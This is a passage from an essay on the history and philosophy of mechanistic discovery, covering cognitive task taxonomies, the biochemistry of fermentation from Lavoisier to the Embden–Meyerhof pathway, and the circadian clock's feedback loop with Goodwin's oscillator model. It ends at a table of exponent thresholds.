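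Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy*, tried to learn how tasks are related without naming any functions. They hid half of the signal in scans from one task and trained a neural network to fill it in. Then they froze the part of the network that encodes the scan and tested how well it helped to fill in scans from another task, using only 1% of the usual training data for that task. If it helps a lot, the two tasks presumably have something in common. They did this for all 506 ordered pairs of 23 task conditions and for several hundred combinations.

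The tasks of moving the left foot, the right hand and the tongue were closely related to one another but helped little with other tasks. Help was often one-sided, with task A helping task B more than B helped A, which an ordinary list of categories cannot express. But psychologists had designed and named all 23 conditions, eight of which were variants of a single working-memory test. The network could reveal relations among these conditions, but nothing about a function that none of them engaged. In *Exploring Cognitive Space*, Ponce, Wassermann and Thirion (2025) use the existing vocabulary openly. They label each scan with concepts from the Cognitive Atlas, a public catalogue of mental functions, and use the data only to determine how much each concept contributes.

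### More than one way to divide a capacity

The trouble with lists arises because, more generally, different sets of operations could produce the same behaviour. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) reviews the philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt's conclusion from this that a functional analysis on its own shows only how a system could do something.

The capacity to repeat a word one has just heard can be analysed in more than one way. On Wernicke's analysis, the listener passes the stored sound of the word to the region that controls speech. On another, the listener works out what the word means, finds a word with that meaning, and pronounces it. On either analysis, someone who hears "dog" says "dog". People can also repeat nonsense such as "blick", so they can't always rely on meaning, but behaviour alone doesn't show which method they use for ordinary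 words.

Von Eckardt's solution is localisation, which requires the model to match the structure of the brain as well. Ylikoski similarly replies that behavioural studies rule out many analyses but leave many others, and that evidence from the brain, development and evolution can then rule out more of those.

This has worked fairly well for repetition. Some patients with brain damage can repeat sentences they do not understand, so there must be a route from sound to speech that bypasses meaning. Patients with conduction aphasia often fail to repeat a sentence but give its gist in other words, which suggests that a route through meaning also exists and that they fall back on it. These findings are a reason to drop the original assumption that only one of the two analyses was right. It is still unclear how much healthy people rely on each route.

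Schierwagen does not think that localisation helps much, because one function may be spread over many places in the brain and one place may serve many functions. That is true, and it refutes Gall's theory. It is much less of a problem for complex localisation, which allows both, as long as researchers can still find out what each part contributes.

Piai and colleagues, following Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver, describe a circle that seems harder to escape. To find out whether two tasks draw on the same capacity, a researcher might check whether they use the same mechanism in the brain. But two mechanisms can look the same in a coarse description and different in a fine one, so the researcher has to decide how fine the description should be, and also where a mechanism ends. For instance, certain brain rhythms weaken just before a person retrieves a word, and researchers can count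 this as part of word retrieval or as a condition that merely makes it possible. They make both decisions based on what they already take the capacity to be. The patients who repeat without understanding were informative only because neurologists had already thought to test repetition and understanding separately.

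## Fermentation: chemistry supplies the candidate reactions

Biochemists trying to explain fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, had a much better list of operations than anyone has had for the mind. Organic chemists already knew many of the things sugar can turn into in a flask, and it was reasonable to expect some of the same reactions in a yeast cell. This list led biochemists to several steps of the real process. It also led them to accept the compound methylglyoxal as the central intermediate for about twenty years, and gave them no reason to expect that phosphate would matter.

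### A balance sheet without steps

In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier compared the elements in sugar with the elements in its products. The London biochemist Arthur Harden (1914), in *Alcoholic Fermentation*, reprints the figures. Lavoisier's 95.9 pounds of sugar contained 26.8 pounds of carbon, 7.7 of hydrogen and 61.4 of oxygen. The alcohol, the carbon dioxide and a little acetic acid together contained 27.2, 9.8 and 58.5, so almost nothing had gone missing. The analyses were badly wrong (the sugar really held 40.4 pounds of carbon), and Lavoisier came close to the right answer only because the errors happened to cancel. In modern notation the answer is

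C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₆O + 2 CO₂

Lavoisier concluded that sugar splits into two parts, one of which takes oxygen from the other. This is correct but incomplete, because his balance of starting materials and products, like Liebig's figures for food and waste, does not show what happens in between.

Bechtel, in *Mental Mechanisms*, uses this period as a warning to psychologists. Some investigators described the operations inside an organism in the same terms as the behaviour of the whole, and others described them in terms of chemical elements. Neither approach worked, and biochemistry began to succeed when researchers found operations of an intermediate size, which act on groups of atoms within a molecule.

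For much of the nineteenth century, chemists and biologists argued about whether fermentation had chemical steps of its own. Liebig thought that a decaying substance in the yeast passed its instability on to the sugar. Louis Pasteur held that fermentation was an act of living cells, but said he was completely ignorant of what the chemical act consisted of.

### One enzyme for the whole process

In 1896 Eduard Buchner and his brother Hans were grinding yeast with sand to make a medical preparation. They mixed in a fine porous earth and squeezed out the juice with a hydraulic press. The juice spoiled quickly, so they added sugar as a preservative, and Eduard noticed that the sugar was fermenting although the cells were gone. The juice still fermented sugar after he added chloroform, passed it through a fine filter or dried it to a powder, but not after he heated it to 50 °C. In 1897 Buchner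 concluded that fermentation is caused by a dissolved substance, which he named zymase.

Pasteur had tried and failed to get the same result by grinding and freezing yeast. Harden suspects that Pasteur was unlucky with his yeast, since one variety from a Paris brewery gave inactive extracts no matter how they were prepared.

This was a direct localisation, in an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction without being used up). It was progress because researchers could now filter, heat and dilute the agent that caused fermentation, but it did not show how sugar becomes alcohol. Bechtel notes in *Building Interlevel Theories* that two of Buchner's contemporaries, Neumeister and Wroblewski, already argued that several enzymes were involved. They also believed that these enzymes formed a complex structure in the cell's living substance, and Buchner's side rejected both ideas together. Neumeister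 and Wroblewski were right that there were several enzymes, and biochemists then spent several decades purifying them, as *The vast landscape of carbohydrate fermentation in prokaryotes* recounts.

### What chemists knew about breaking sugar

To divide fermentation into steps, researchers looked at what alkalis do to sugar. In a weak alkali, glucose, fructose and mannose turn into one another. A stronger alkali or longer exposure breaks the sugar down. In experiments that Jakob Meisenheimer published in 1908, between 30 and 54% of the sugar became lactic acid, which has three carbon atoms, while perhaps 1% became alcohol and carbon dioxide.

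Glucose has six carbon atoms, so it looked as if the molecule breaks in the middle. Chemists tried to catch the fragments by adding substances that combine with them. Some obtained a compound that could have come from methylglyoxal, though also from other three-carbon molecules. In 1905 Windaus and Knoop treated glucose with ammonia and zinc hydroxide and got a different derivative of methylglyoxal. By 1914 most chemists in the field thought that alkalis work like this:

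C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₃H₆O₃ (glyceraldehyde)

C₃H₆O₃ → C₃H₄O₂ (methylglyoxal) + H₂O

C₃H₄O₂ + H₂O → C₃H₆O₃ (lactic acid, which has the same atoms as glyceraldehyde in another arrangement)

If lactic acid then lost carbon dioxide, it would leave alcohol:

C₃H₆O₃ → C₂H₆O + CO₂

The chemist Alfred Wohl proposed nearly this sequence for yeast. It uses only a few types of reaction, all familiar from the laboratory: breaking a carbon chain, removing water, adding water, and splitting off carbon dioxide. Adolf von Baeyer had pointed out in 1870 that removing water and putting it back in a different place shifts oxygen towards the middle of the chain, which should make the chain easier to break there. Other schemes added oxidation and reduction, in which one molecule loses hydrogen and another gains it. Domain theory therefore supplied both the candidate intermediates and the operations that might connect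 them.

Biochemists also had a test for candidate intermediates, which Arthur Slator stated clearly in 1906. If an intermediate does not accumulate during fermentation, yeast must use it at least as fast as it forms. So yeast should ferment a true intermediate at least as fast as it ferments sugar.

Lactic acid failed this test. Buchner and Meisenheimer had argued since 1904 that it was an intermediate, because yeast juice sometimes made a little lactic acid and sometimes used a little up. But they eventually confirmed with a pure culture that living yeast does not ferment it, and recognised this as decisive. Wohl tried to save the idea by suggesting that a newly formed lactic acid molecule is briefly very hot and therefore much more reactive than lactic acid from a bottle. Tafel replied that a molecule that breaks up the instant it forms is not an intermediate.

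Slator's reasoning is sound, but the experiment has a weakness. The researcher has to assume that yeast treats a substance added from outside in the same way as a molecule made inside the cell. Harden lists several ways this assumption can fail. The substance may not get through the cell wall, may poison the enzymes at the concentration used, or may turn into something else first.

### Phosphate, and a substance that survives boiling

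Harden and his colleague William Young discovered phosphate's effect on fermentation through an experiment on antibodies. Harden had found that blood serum made yeast juice ferment 60 to 80% more sugar, and supposed that it protected zymase from the juice's own digestive enzymes. He hoped that boiled yeast juice would do the same. Adding an equal volume of it doubled the carbon dioxide, but the digestive enzymes had little to do with the increase. Harden and Young traced most of it to two unrelated ingredients, phosphate and what they called the co-enzyme.

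To measure the effect of phosphate, they took 25 cubic centimetres (cc) of juice with plenty of sugar, waited an hour for the juice to use up its own free phosphate, and added a known dose. Fermentation sped up sharply and then fell back to a slow, steady rate. They multiplied that final rate by the length of the experiment to estimate how much gas the juice would have given off without the added phosphate, and subtracted that from the total.

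| Carbon dioxide, in cc | Glucose | Mannose | Fructose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate, per five minutes | 9.6 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Final rate, per five minutes | 1.1 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Total in 55 minutes | 49.7 | 47.8 | 47.6 |
| Estimate without added phosphate | 12.1 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Extra, at standard temperature and pressure | 34.4 | 34.0 | 32.6 |

One molecule of carbon dioxide for each phosphate would have come to 32.6 cc. In another experiment, they gave the same juice two equal doses of phosphate, one after the other. The first dose produced 38 cc of extra gas and the second 39 cc, compared with a calculated 38.9 cc for each.

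A match this close meant that phosphate was taking part in a definite reaction. After each burst the phosphate was no longer free. It had combined with sugar to form hexosediphosphate, a six-carbon sugar carrying two phosphate groups, and the compound was the same whichever of the three sugars they used. Harden and Young summed this up in two equations, in which R stands for a metal such as sodium:

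(1) 2 C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 R₂HPO₄ → 2 CO₂ + 2 C₂H₆O + 2 H₂O + C₆H₁₀O₄(PO₄R₂)₂

(2) C₆H₁₀O₄(PO₄R₂)₂ + 2 H₂O → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 R₂HPO₄

In the first reaction, two molecules of sugar react together. One becomes alcohol and carbon dioxide, and the other becomes hexosediphosphate. In the second, an enzyme slowly frees the phosphate from the hexosediphosphate, so the first reaction can use it again. The burst shows how fast the first reaction can go, and the slow rate afterwards shows how fast the second supplies it with phosphate.

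The first equation also implies that if phosphate is plentiful and sugar scarce, only half the sugar should ferment in the burst. Harden and Young got between 26.5 and 28.9 cc of carbon dioxide from 0.2 grams of sugar, whereas complete fermentation would have given about 50 cc. When they removed nearly all the phosphate from a sample of juice, it gave off only 1.4 cc, compared with 25.8 cc after they put a little back.

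Adding the two equations cancels the phosphate and the hexosediphosphate, leaving Lavoisier's balance. So nobody could have discovered the role of phosphate by comparing what goes into fermentation with what comes out.

Harden and Young found the co-enzyme by forcing juice through a film of gelatin at a pressure of 50 atmospheres. The enzymes stayed behind in the residue, and the small molecules went through. Neither portion could ferment sugar alone, but the two together were almost as active as the original juice. Boiled juice restored the residue's activity as well as the filtered liquid did. In one trial, 25 cc of the residue produced 0.4 cc of gas alone and 268 cc with boiled juice. So the substance missing from the residue was small and survived boiling, unlike zymase.

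Phosphate alone did not revive the residue, so the co-enzyme was not just phosphate. Juice that had digested itself before boiling also failed to revive the residue, although this juice was full of free phosphate. In 1914 Harden still called the co-enzyme's chemical nature unknown and its function even more obscure.

### Why phosphate had no place in the scheme

By then Harden had good evidence that fermentation requires phosphate, but nobody could say what the phosphate was for. The reactions that chemists used as their guide did not help, because alkalis break down sugar without phosphate.

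The obvious idea was that hexosediphosphate is an intermediate between sugar and alcohol. Leonid Iwanoff proposed something close to this in 1909: sugar first becomes a three-carbon compound with a phosphate attached, which then breaks down into alcohol, carbon dioxide and free phosphate. Harden objected that the burst of fermentation ends just when the phosphate compound is most abundant. If the compound were an intermediate, fermentation should be fastest then. Living yeast also failed to ferment hexosediphosphate when researchers supplied it, which ruled it out by Slator's test.

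Harden and Young therefore treated the compound as a side product rather than an intermediate in the pathway. They suggested that when one sugar molecule takes up two phosphates, another becomes unstable and breaks down. This fitted all their measurements, but it was chemically odd because it did not explain how a reaction of one molecule could make another break down.

Their objection to Iwanoff holds for a simple chain, in which more of an intermediate means more of the next product, but not if the next step also needs something that has run out. This possibility was hard to see while the co-enzyme was still poorly understood.

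### The methylglyoxal scheme

Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb kept phosphate out and built a complete pathway from three-carbon compounds. Their scheme, which they sketched in 1913, begins by splitting glucose and removing water:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₃H₄O₂ (methylglyoxal) + 2 H₂O

Two molecules of methylglyoxal then react with water. One gains hydrogen and becomes glycerol, and the other is left as pyruvic acid:

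2 C₃H₄O₂ + 2 H₂O → C₃H₈O₃ (glycerol) + C₃H₄O₃ (pyruvic acid)

Chemists knew this type of exchange between aldehydes as the Cannizzaro reaction. Pyruvic acid next loses carbon dioxide:

C₃H₄O₃ → C₂H₄O (acetaldehyde) + CO₂

From then on, acetaldehyde takes the hydrogen instead of the second methylglyoxal, and becomes alcohol:

C₃H₄O₂ + C₂H₄O + H₂O → C₃H₄O₃ + C₂H₆O (alcohol)

The last two reactions can alternate for as long as methylglyoxal is supplied, because each produces a reactant for the other. The glycerol reaction is needed only to start them, so it would produce little glycerol. This made the scheme attractive, because Pasteur had found that about 5% of the sugar becomes products other than alcohol and carbon dioxide, including glycerol.

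Experiments supported much of the scheme. Yeast contains an enzyme that breaks down pyruvic acid about as fast as yeast ferments the equivalent amount of sugar. Neuberg and Kerb gave a kilogram of pyruvic acid to 22 kilograms of yeast and got 241 grams more alcohol than the yeast made by itself, or 360 grams more when they added glycerol, out of a possible 523. Researchers later detected pyruvic acid forming during fermentation by adding a substance that removed it from the mixture. Sergei Kostytscheff showed that yeast can turn acetaldehyde into alcohol. Pyruvic acid and acetaldehyde are both still in the accepted pathway.

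None of this was evidence for methylglyoxal. The case for it was that chemists could get its derivatives from sugar, that it turns easily into lactic acid, and that it is closely related to pyruvic acid. Researchers gave it to living yeast, dried yeast and yeast juice, and none of them fermented it. The result with juice was weaker than the others because the dose was high enough to slow the juice's own fermentation. In 1914 Harden was still waiting for proof that yeast could ferment methylglyoxal.

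The scheme survived even though the proof did not come. According to Bechtel, supporters blamed the failure on the artificial way in which experimenters had added methylglyoxal, and said that methylglyoxal made inside the cell would behave differently. The general requirement that yeast must be able to act on every intermediate nevertheless remained standard, and *Mechanism of Enzyme Action (1929)* still upholds it.

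Biochemists used a test to exclude hexosediphosphate but excused methylglyoxal from the same test, and they were wrong about both compounds. Excusing either one was reasonable by itself, since an added substance can behave differently from one formed during fermentation. They excused methylglyoxal mostly because it fitted a series of reactions that chemists understood, while hexosediphosphate, a sugar with two phosphates, did not.

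### Embden's guess from muscle

The solution came from research on muscle, which turns sugar into lactic acid by almost the same steps as yeast uses to make alcohol. In 1912 Gustav Embden pressed juice from muscle, as Buchner had from yeast, and found that lactic acid built up in it. Adding glucose did not increase the yield, so Embden supposed that the acid came from another precursor. Working muscle was already known to release phosphoric acid, and the two acids appeared in the juice in equal numbers of molecules, which suggested a precursor that contained both. In 1914 Embden and his colleagues found that muscle juice made more lactic acid when they added Harden and Young's hexosediphosphate.

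The clue was partly misleading, because most of the phosphate that a working muscle releases comes from other compounds, which nobody had yet discovered. But the clue gave Embden a reason that a chemist studying alkalis did not have to take phosphate seriously.

Most researchers kept using the methylglyoxal scheme. In 1930 Fritz Lipmann and Karl Lohmann poisoned an extract with fluoride and obtained a phosphate compound that was unusually hard to break down. That year Ragnar Nilsson also found phosphoglyceric acid, a three-carbon acid with one phosphate, but took it for a by-product of fermentation. Embden saw how the two results could fit together. In 1933, with Deuticke and Kraft, he proposed that hexosediphosphate splits into two three-carbon molecules that each keep a phosphate, and that phosphoglyceric acid lies on the main route.

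Bechtel credits Embden with introducing intermediates that carry phosphate, though Harden records that Iwanoff had already suggested one for yeast. Embden's contribution was to propose such intermediates throughout a series of reactions and to fit compounds that others had isolated into that series. The evidence was still thin, and one compound that the scheme required had not turned up in experiments. Other biochemists, above all Otto Meyerhof, corrected and completed the scheme during the rest of the decade.

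| | Neuberg and Kerb | Embden, 1933 | Embden–Meyerhof pathway, about 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What splits in two | Glucose | Hexosediphosphate | Hexosediphosphate, which the cell makes partly with phosphate from ATP |
| Three-carbon product | Methylglyoxal | Triosephosphate | Triosephosphate |
| Main oxidation | Methylglyoxal to pyruvic acid | Triosephosphate to phosphoglyceric acid | Triosephosphate to diphosphoglyceric acid, which takes up free phosphate |
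| What receives the hydrogen | Methylglyoxal at first, then acetaldehyde | Another triosephosphate at first, later pyruvic acid | NAD, which passes it to acetaldehyde in yeast or pyruvic acid in muscle |
| What happens to the phosphate | It has no role | It comes off when pyruvic acid forms | It passes to ADP and makes ATP |
| End product | Alcohol | Lactic acid | Either |

In both schemes, sugar breaks into equal halves, one compound loses hydrogen and another gains it, and pyruvic acid is an intermediate. Researchers had drawn suitable types of reaction from chemistry, but they were wrong about which molecules undergo them.

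### From a chain to a linked system

Embden's scheme still did not explain why a cell attaches phosphate to sugar and then removes it. Meyerhof approached this question through energy. For years he and the physiologist A. V. Hill had measured the heat muscles give off, and lactic acid formation could not account for all the heat of a contraction.

In the late 1920s biochemists found two compounds in muscle, phosphocreatine and ATP, that release a lot of heat when they lose phosphate. Einar Lundsgaard then discovered, while studying something else, that muscles poisoned with iodoacetate can still contract for a while without making lactic acid, using up phosphocreatine as they do so. Breaking down sugar therefore does not directly power contraction.

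In 1931 Meyerhof, Lohmann and Meyer recognised ATP as a critical part of Harden and Young's co-enzyme. A year later Meyerhof and Lohmann proposed that the formation of lactic acid supplies the energy to rebuild ATP, and that phosphate groups carry this energy from one reaction to another. Critics complained that Meyerhof called reactions "coupled" without writing equations for them. Meyerhof replied that the term was deliberately vague because nobody yet knew enough to be more precise. This seems a fair defence, since the proposal showed others what sort of reaction to look for. In 1934 Parnas, Ostern and Mann found a stage between phosphoglyceric acid and pyruvic acid that transfers phosphate. In 1937 Dorothy Needham calculated that muscle makes more phosphocreatine than this stage alone can account for, and predicted a second stage, which she and Pillai confirmed the same year.

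The other link is NAD, whose role Otto Warburg's work on co-enzymes explained. NAD takes hydrogen from triosephosphate and gives it to acetaldehyde near the end of the pathway. A cell has only a little NAD, so the earlier step soon stops unless the later one keeps removing the hydrogen. Bechtel, in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms*, points out that textbooks draw fermentation as a straight line from glucose to alcohol, with NAD off to one side. But NAD's path is a loop that connects distant steps.

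ATP forms a loop as well. Leaving out water and hydrogen, the pathway from one glucose is:

glucose + 2 ATP → hexosediphosphate + 2 ADP

hexosediphosphate + 2 phosphate + 4 ADP → 2 alcohol + 2 CO₂ + 4 ATP

The cell spends two ATP and gets four back. The later steps need ADP, which is ATP that has lost a phosphate, and living yeast gets it by using ATP for growth and other work. This helps to explain why yeast, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen mention, ferments only when both glucose and ADP are available. (They add that oxygen must be absent, which is too strict for brewer's yeast with plenty of sugar.)

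The same bookkeeping explains Harden and Young's results. Bechtel attributes the poor fermentation of hexosediphosphate in their juice to enzymes that were lost when they prepared it. Meyerhof later identified the main loss as the ability to break down ATP. Without it, the juice can get ADP back quickly only by attaching phosphate to more glucose. The two ATP gained from one glucose go into a second glucose, which then stays where it is as hexosediphosphate. Adding up both molecules gives

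2 glucose + 2 phosphate → hexosediphosphate + 2 alcohol + 2 CO₂

which is Harden and Young's first equation, apart from the water. They had measured it correctly. But it describes the pathway in juice that has lost one of its links, and the compound they set aside as a by-product is on the main route.

Bechtel argues that dividing the cell into separate enzyme reactions was necessary but could not by itself have revealed this organisation. Embden and Meyerhof found it because they also asked what the reactions do for a muscle. *Mechanism and Biological Explanation* (2011) argues that loops like these are also a reason to turn to computer models.

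### Does an isolated enzyme behave as it does in the cell?

Biochemists worked out the pathway largely by studying its pieces in extracts, and later by purifying one enzyme at a time. They usually assume that what they learn about the pieces will explain the behaviour of the whole. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson raise two doubts about this assumption, which White (2016) sets out and answers in *Decomposing complexity*. One is that feedback ties the parts of a biochemical pathway together too strongly for the pathway to be nearly decomposable. The other is that pathways may have emergent behaviour, which knowledge of the isolated parts would not explain.

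White rejects both as they stand, and thinks that Bechtel and Richardson make too much of feedback. What researchers need, in White's view, is that the causal laws governing each part stay the same when the part is in the pathway. An enzyme's rate law is a natural example. Suppose that an enzyme works at a rate of

v = 10 S / (K + S)

where S is the amount of the substance it acts on, and K is 1 in a test tube. With S at 1, the rate is 5. Now suppose that in the cell the rate is only 2. Feedback from other enzymes may have lowered S to 0.25, which gives 10 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 2. The interaction is strong, but a researcher who knows the law and the new value of S can still predict the rate. Alternatively, S is still 1, but another protein has attached itself to the enzyme and raised K to 4, which gives 10 / 5 = 2. In this case the test-tube law is wrong for the cell, and no amount of care in applying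 it will help.

This seems a better way to state the problem than near decomposability, since it separates strong interaction from changed behaviour. But White thinks that the laws of biochemical pathways depend heavily on context, so the strategy may often be unwarranted, and that emergence remains possible, though nobody has established it. Richardson has since argued, with Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature*, that cell biology does contain a strong form of emergence, but one that is compatible with explaining every property of a system by its mechanism.

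Relying on laws also faces a philosophical objection. *How is scientific analysis possible?* agrees that something about the parts must stay the same between the simple setting and the complex one, but denies that it can be laws, behaviour or dispositions. A biochemist can still check whether a particular rate law holds in a particular cell, whatever the right metaphysics is.

Harden's data contain a check of this kind. Added phosphate has little or no effect on living yeast, but it roughly doubles the rate of fermentation in yeast killed with acetone and raises it ten to forty times in juice. The more damaged the cell, the less the preparation behaves like living yeast. The loss of ATP breakdown explains much of this difference without any change in the laws of the remaining enzymes, so the case supports White against the worry about feedback. But Harden could not know what was missing,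 and a researcher who studies an incomplete set of parts can go wrong even if every part behaves as it does in the cell.

In 2000, Bas Teusink and colleagues built a computer model of the whole pathway that breaks down glucose in yeast. They measured the kinetics of most of the enzymes, took the rest from the literature, and compared the model's predictions with yeast under the same conditions. Their first model left out the pathway's side branches and never reached the steady state seen in real yeast. After they added branches to glycerol and several other products, the model reached a steady state, and its predicted rates for about half of the enzymes were within a factor of two of those in the cell. For the others, they calculated how much an enzyme's properties would have to differ in the cell to remove the mismatch. Experimenters can look for these differences, but a mismatch could equally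 come from a wrong measurement or from another part missing from the model.

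## The circadian clock: putting the parts back together

Many organisms keep a rhythm of about 24 hours even without cues to the time of day. In 1729 the French scientist Jean-Jacques de Mairan shut plants in a dark cupboard and found that their leaves kept opening and closing every day. Animals in constant darkness also stay rhythmic, but their cycles are usually a little shorter or longer than 24 hours. Bechtel's *Mechanists Must be Holists Too!* explains that this deviation points to an internal source, because an animal responding to some unnoticed daily signal would have a cycle of exactly 24 hours. Biologists call these rhythms circadian, from the Latin for "about a day", and by 1960 they agreed that organisms generate them internally.

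Researchers studying the circadian clock had no list of candidate parts. Biochemists working on yeast could start from how sugar reacts in a flask, but chemists knew of no comparable set of reactions that repeat daily.

### Flies that emerge at the wrong time

Ronald Konopka, a graduate student of Seymour Benzer in California, looked for a part of the clock without any theory of what it would be. He treated fruit flies with a chemical that causes random mutations and watched when their descendants emerged from their pupae. Normal flies emerge around dawn, and they keep to about the same time in total darkness. Konopka found one line that emerged at all hours, one with a 19-hour cycle and one with a 28-hour cycle. All three mutations lay at the same place on the X chromosome. In 1971 Konopka and Benzer concluded that the mutations affected a single gene, which they named period.

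A screen like this needs very little domain theory. Konopka had to assume that a change in one gene could disturb the rhythm, and that a fly with a faulty clock would live long enough for him to notice. The loss of the rhythm is weak evidence by itself, because many kinds of damage could stop a clock. The short and long cycles are better evidence, because random damage seldom makes a clock run fast but regularly. The gene therefore probably has something to do with setting the pace.

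This direct localisation of timekeeping had the usual weakness, because for more than a decade nobody knew what the gene's product was or what it did.

### A protein mistaken for another type

In 1984 two groups isolated the gene, one led by Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash and the other by Michael Young. They could then work out the amino acid sequence of its protein, PER, and compare it with the sequences of known proteins. Biologists routinely make this comparison because proteins with similar sequences often have similar functions.

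PER has a stretch in which two amino acids, threonine and glycine, alternate about twenty times. This stretch resembles one in a rat proteoglycan, a protein that carries long chains of sugar. In the rat protein, glycine alternates with serine, which is chemically similar to threonine, and the sugar chains attach to the serines. In 1986 both groups proposed that PER was a proteoglycan too.

Proteoglycans occur mostly on cell surfaces and in the spaces between cells, so the resemblance led researchers to look there. In 1987 Young's group reported that neighbouring cells in the salivary glands were more strongly connected in short-period flies than in normal ones, and less strongly in arrhythmic flies. This suggested that PER might set the clock's pace by adjusting how cells communicate, but later experiments failed to confirm the result.

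The repeated stretch was a poor guide to what PER does. Hall and Rosbash's group deleted it in 1987, and the flies still kept daily rhythms. A year later, other researchers noticed that a different part of PER resembles Single-minded, a protein that works in the cell nucleus. This resemblance suggested that PER was involved in controlling genes, which proved a much more useful lead. Both suggestions came from comparing PER with other proteins. The first comparison was misleading because a simple repeat can occur in proteins that have little else in common.

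### A loop with question marks

In 1990 Paul Hardin, Hall and Rosbash measured the period gene's messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of a gene that a cell uses as a template for making protein. The amount of mRNA in the flies' heads rose and fell every day, and PER followed about eight hours later. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, report that these molecular rhythms matched the flies' behaviour and were short, long or absent in the corresponding mutants.

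The arrhythmic flies make no working PER, but they still make period mRNA. When Hardin and colleagues gave these flies a working copy of the gene, the mRNA from their own faulty copy began to cycle as well. So PER, directly or indirectly, affects the mRNA of its own gene.

Hardin and colleagues proposed a negative feedback loop in which the cell copies the gene into mRNA and makes PER from it, and PER then somehow reduces its own production. As PER breaks down, production recovers and the cycle starts again. Their diagram contained question marks because they did not know whether the signal that closed the loop was PER itself, something made from it, or even an activity of the fly such as waking. They also left open whether the signal prevented the cell from copying the gene or only from making protein from the mRNA.

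### Filling in a known type of mechanism

In *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, the philosopher Lindley Darden (2002) describes three ways of reasoning towards a mechanism. She calls them "compiled hindsight", meaning advice drawn from past cases, whether or not the scientists in those cases reasoned this way.

One is schema instantiation, which means filling the roles in a schema, an abstract outline of a type of mechanism. Biologists have filled in the schema of variation followed by selection, for example, for both the evolution of species and the way the immune system produces antibodies. For the clock, the schema was a gene whose product represses it. François Jacob and Jacques Monod had described this sort of repression in bacteria around 1960. Hardin and colleagues filled three of the roles with the period gene, its mRNA and PER, and put question marks in the roles they could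 not yet fill.

Another strategy, modular subassembly, is to build a candidate mechanism from types of component that a field already knows. Biologists studying the clock already knew one such module, the process that makes a protein from a gene. They needed one more, something that attaches to DNA and turns the gene on or off.

Darden's third strategy, chaining, helps to show why. A researcher who knows one stage of a mechanism reasons forwards to what it could cause, or backwards to what could have caused it. PER has no region that could attach to DNA, so it could not repress its gene alone, and researchers looked for other genes that alter the rhythm. In 1994 a screen of mutant mice found a gene called Clock, whose protein does attach to DNA, and flies have a version of it too. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe the rest of the fly's loop in *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian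 Mechanisms*. CLOCK pairs with a protein called CYCLE, and the pair switches on the period gene. PER pairs with another protein, TIMELESS, enters the nucleus, and stops CLOCK and CYCLE from attaching to the gene.

The proteoglycan proposal also came from reasoning forwards, from a feature of a protein to its function. The strategy itself does not show which features are informative. A schema can also lack a role for something important. Darden's example is protein synthesis, which biochemists first tried to explain as an ordinary chemical reaction driven by energy. That schema had no role for nucleic acids, which set the order of the amino acids. Neuberg's scheme for fermentation similarly had no role for phosphate.

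### Three equations and the number eight

By the late 1990s biologists could draw a detailed diagram of the loop. The diagram showed what acts on what, but not whether the loop would keep oscillating, as a clock must. Negative feedback was best known for keeping things steady, as when a thermostat holds a temperature nearly constant. Many feedback loops oscillate a few times after a disturbance and then settle.

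To find out whether a loop will settle, researchers write equations for it. The biologist Brian Goodwin published a simple set in 1965, 25 years before anyone had a clock loop to apply it to:

dX/dt = k₁ / (K + Zⁿ) − k₄X

dY/dt = k₂X − k₅Y

dZ/dt = k₃Y − k₆Z

X is the amount of mRNA, Y the amount of protein made from it, and Z the amount of a repressor that the protein helps to produce. The left side of each equation is the rate at which one of these amounts changes. The last term in each is the rate of decay, which rises with the amount of the molecule. The cell makes Y at a rate proportional to X, and Z at a rate proportional to Y. Only the first term of the first equation is more complicated. It describes how fast the cell copies the gene, which is fastest when there is no repressor and slows as Z increases. K sets how much repressor it takes to slow the copying, and the exponent n sets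 how abruptly it slows. Biologists often interpret n as roughly the number of repressor molecules that must act together.

Suppose that all three decay rates are equal, and call the shared rate a. The loop has one resting state, in which production exactly balances decay for each molecule. The question is what happens after a small disturbance. Write x, y and z for small departures from the resting amounts, and g for how steeply production of X falls as Z rises. Then

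dx/dt = −gz − ax

dy/dt = k₂x − ay

dz/dt = k₃y − az

If the departures all change as e^(λt), substituting this into the three equations gives

(λ + a)³ = −g k₂ k₃

A disturbance grows if some solution λ has a positive real part, and fades if none has. The slope g follows from the formula for repression, and because production balances decay at rest, most of the constants cancel. What is left is

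g k₂ k₃ = a³np, where p = Zⁿ / (K + Zⁿ)

Here p is the degree of repression at rest, from 0 for a gene working at full speed to nearly 1 for a gene that is almost shut off. The number −1 has three cube roots, −1 and ½ ± (√3/2)i. Using the last two gives a pair of solutions with the real part

a × [ ½ (np)^(1/3) − 1 ]

This is positive only if np is greater than 8. Since p is always less than 1, n must be greater than 8.

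The number has a fairly intuitive explanation. Repression turns a rise in Z into a fall in production. That fall must arrive half a cycle late to sustain an oscillation, so each of the three steps must delay the signal by a sixth of a cycle. A delay of that length also halves the signal's relative size, because production reverses before the molecule's level has caught up. The three steps together reduce the signal to an eighth, so repression must magnify it eightfold to make up the loss, and n is the most it can magnify a small change.

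The loop's diagram is the same for n = 10 and n = 4, but only with n = 10 can the loop keep oscillating. It does so if repression holds the gene below a fifth of its maximum rate at steady state. With n = 4, even almost complete repression leaves each swing only about 39% as large as the one before, so the oscillations soon die out.

The assumption of equal decay rates is generous to the model. According to *On the functional diversity of dynamical behaviour*, unequal rates only raise the threshold. Extra steps lower it, because each then has to supply less of the delay and so weakens the signal less. For a loop of N steps with equal decay rates, n must exceed 1/cosᴺ(π/N):

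| Steps in the loop | Exponent must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | No exponent is enough |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 2.4 |

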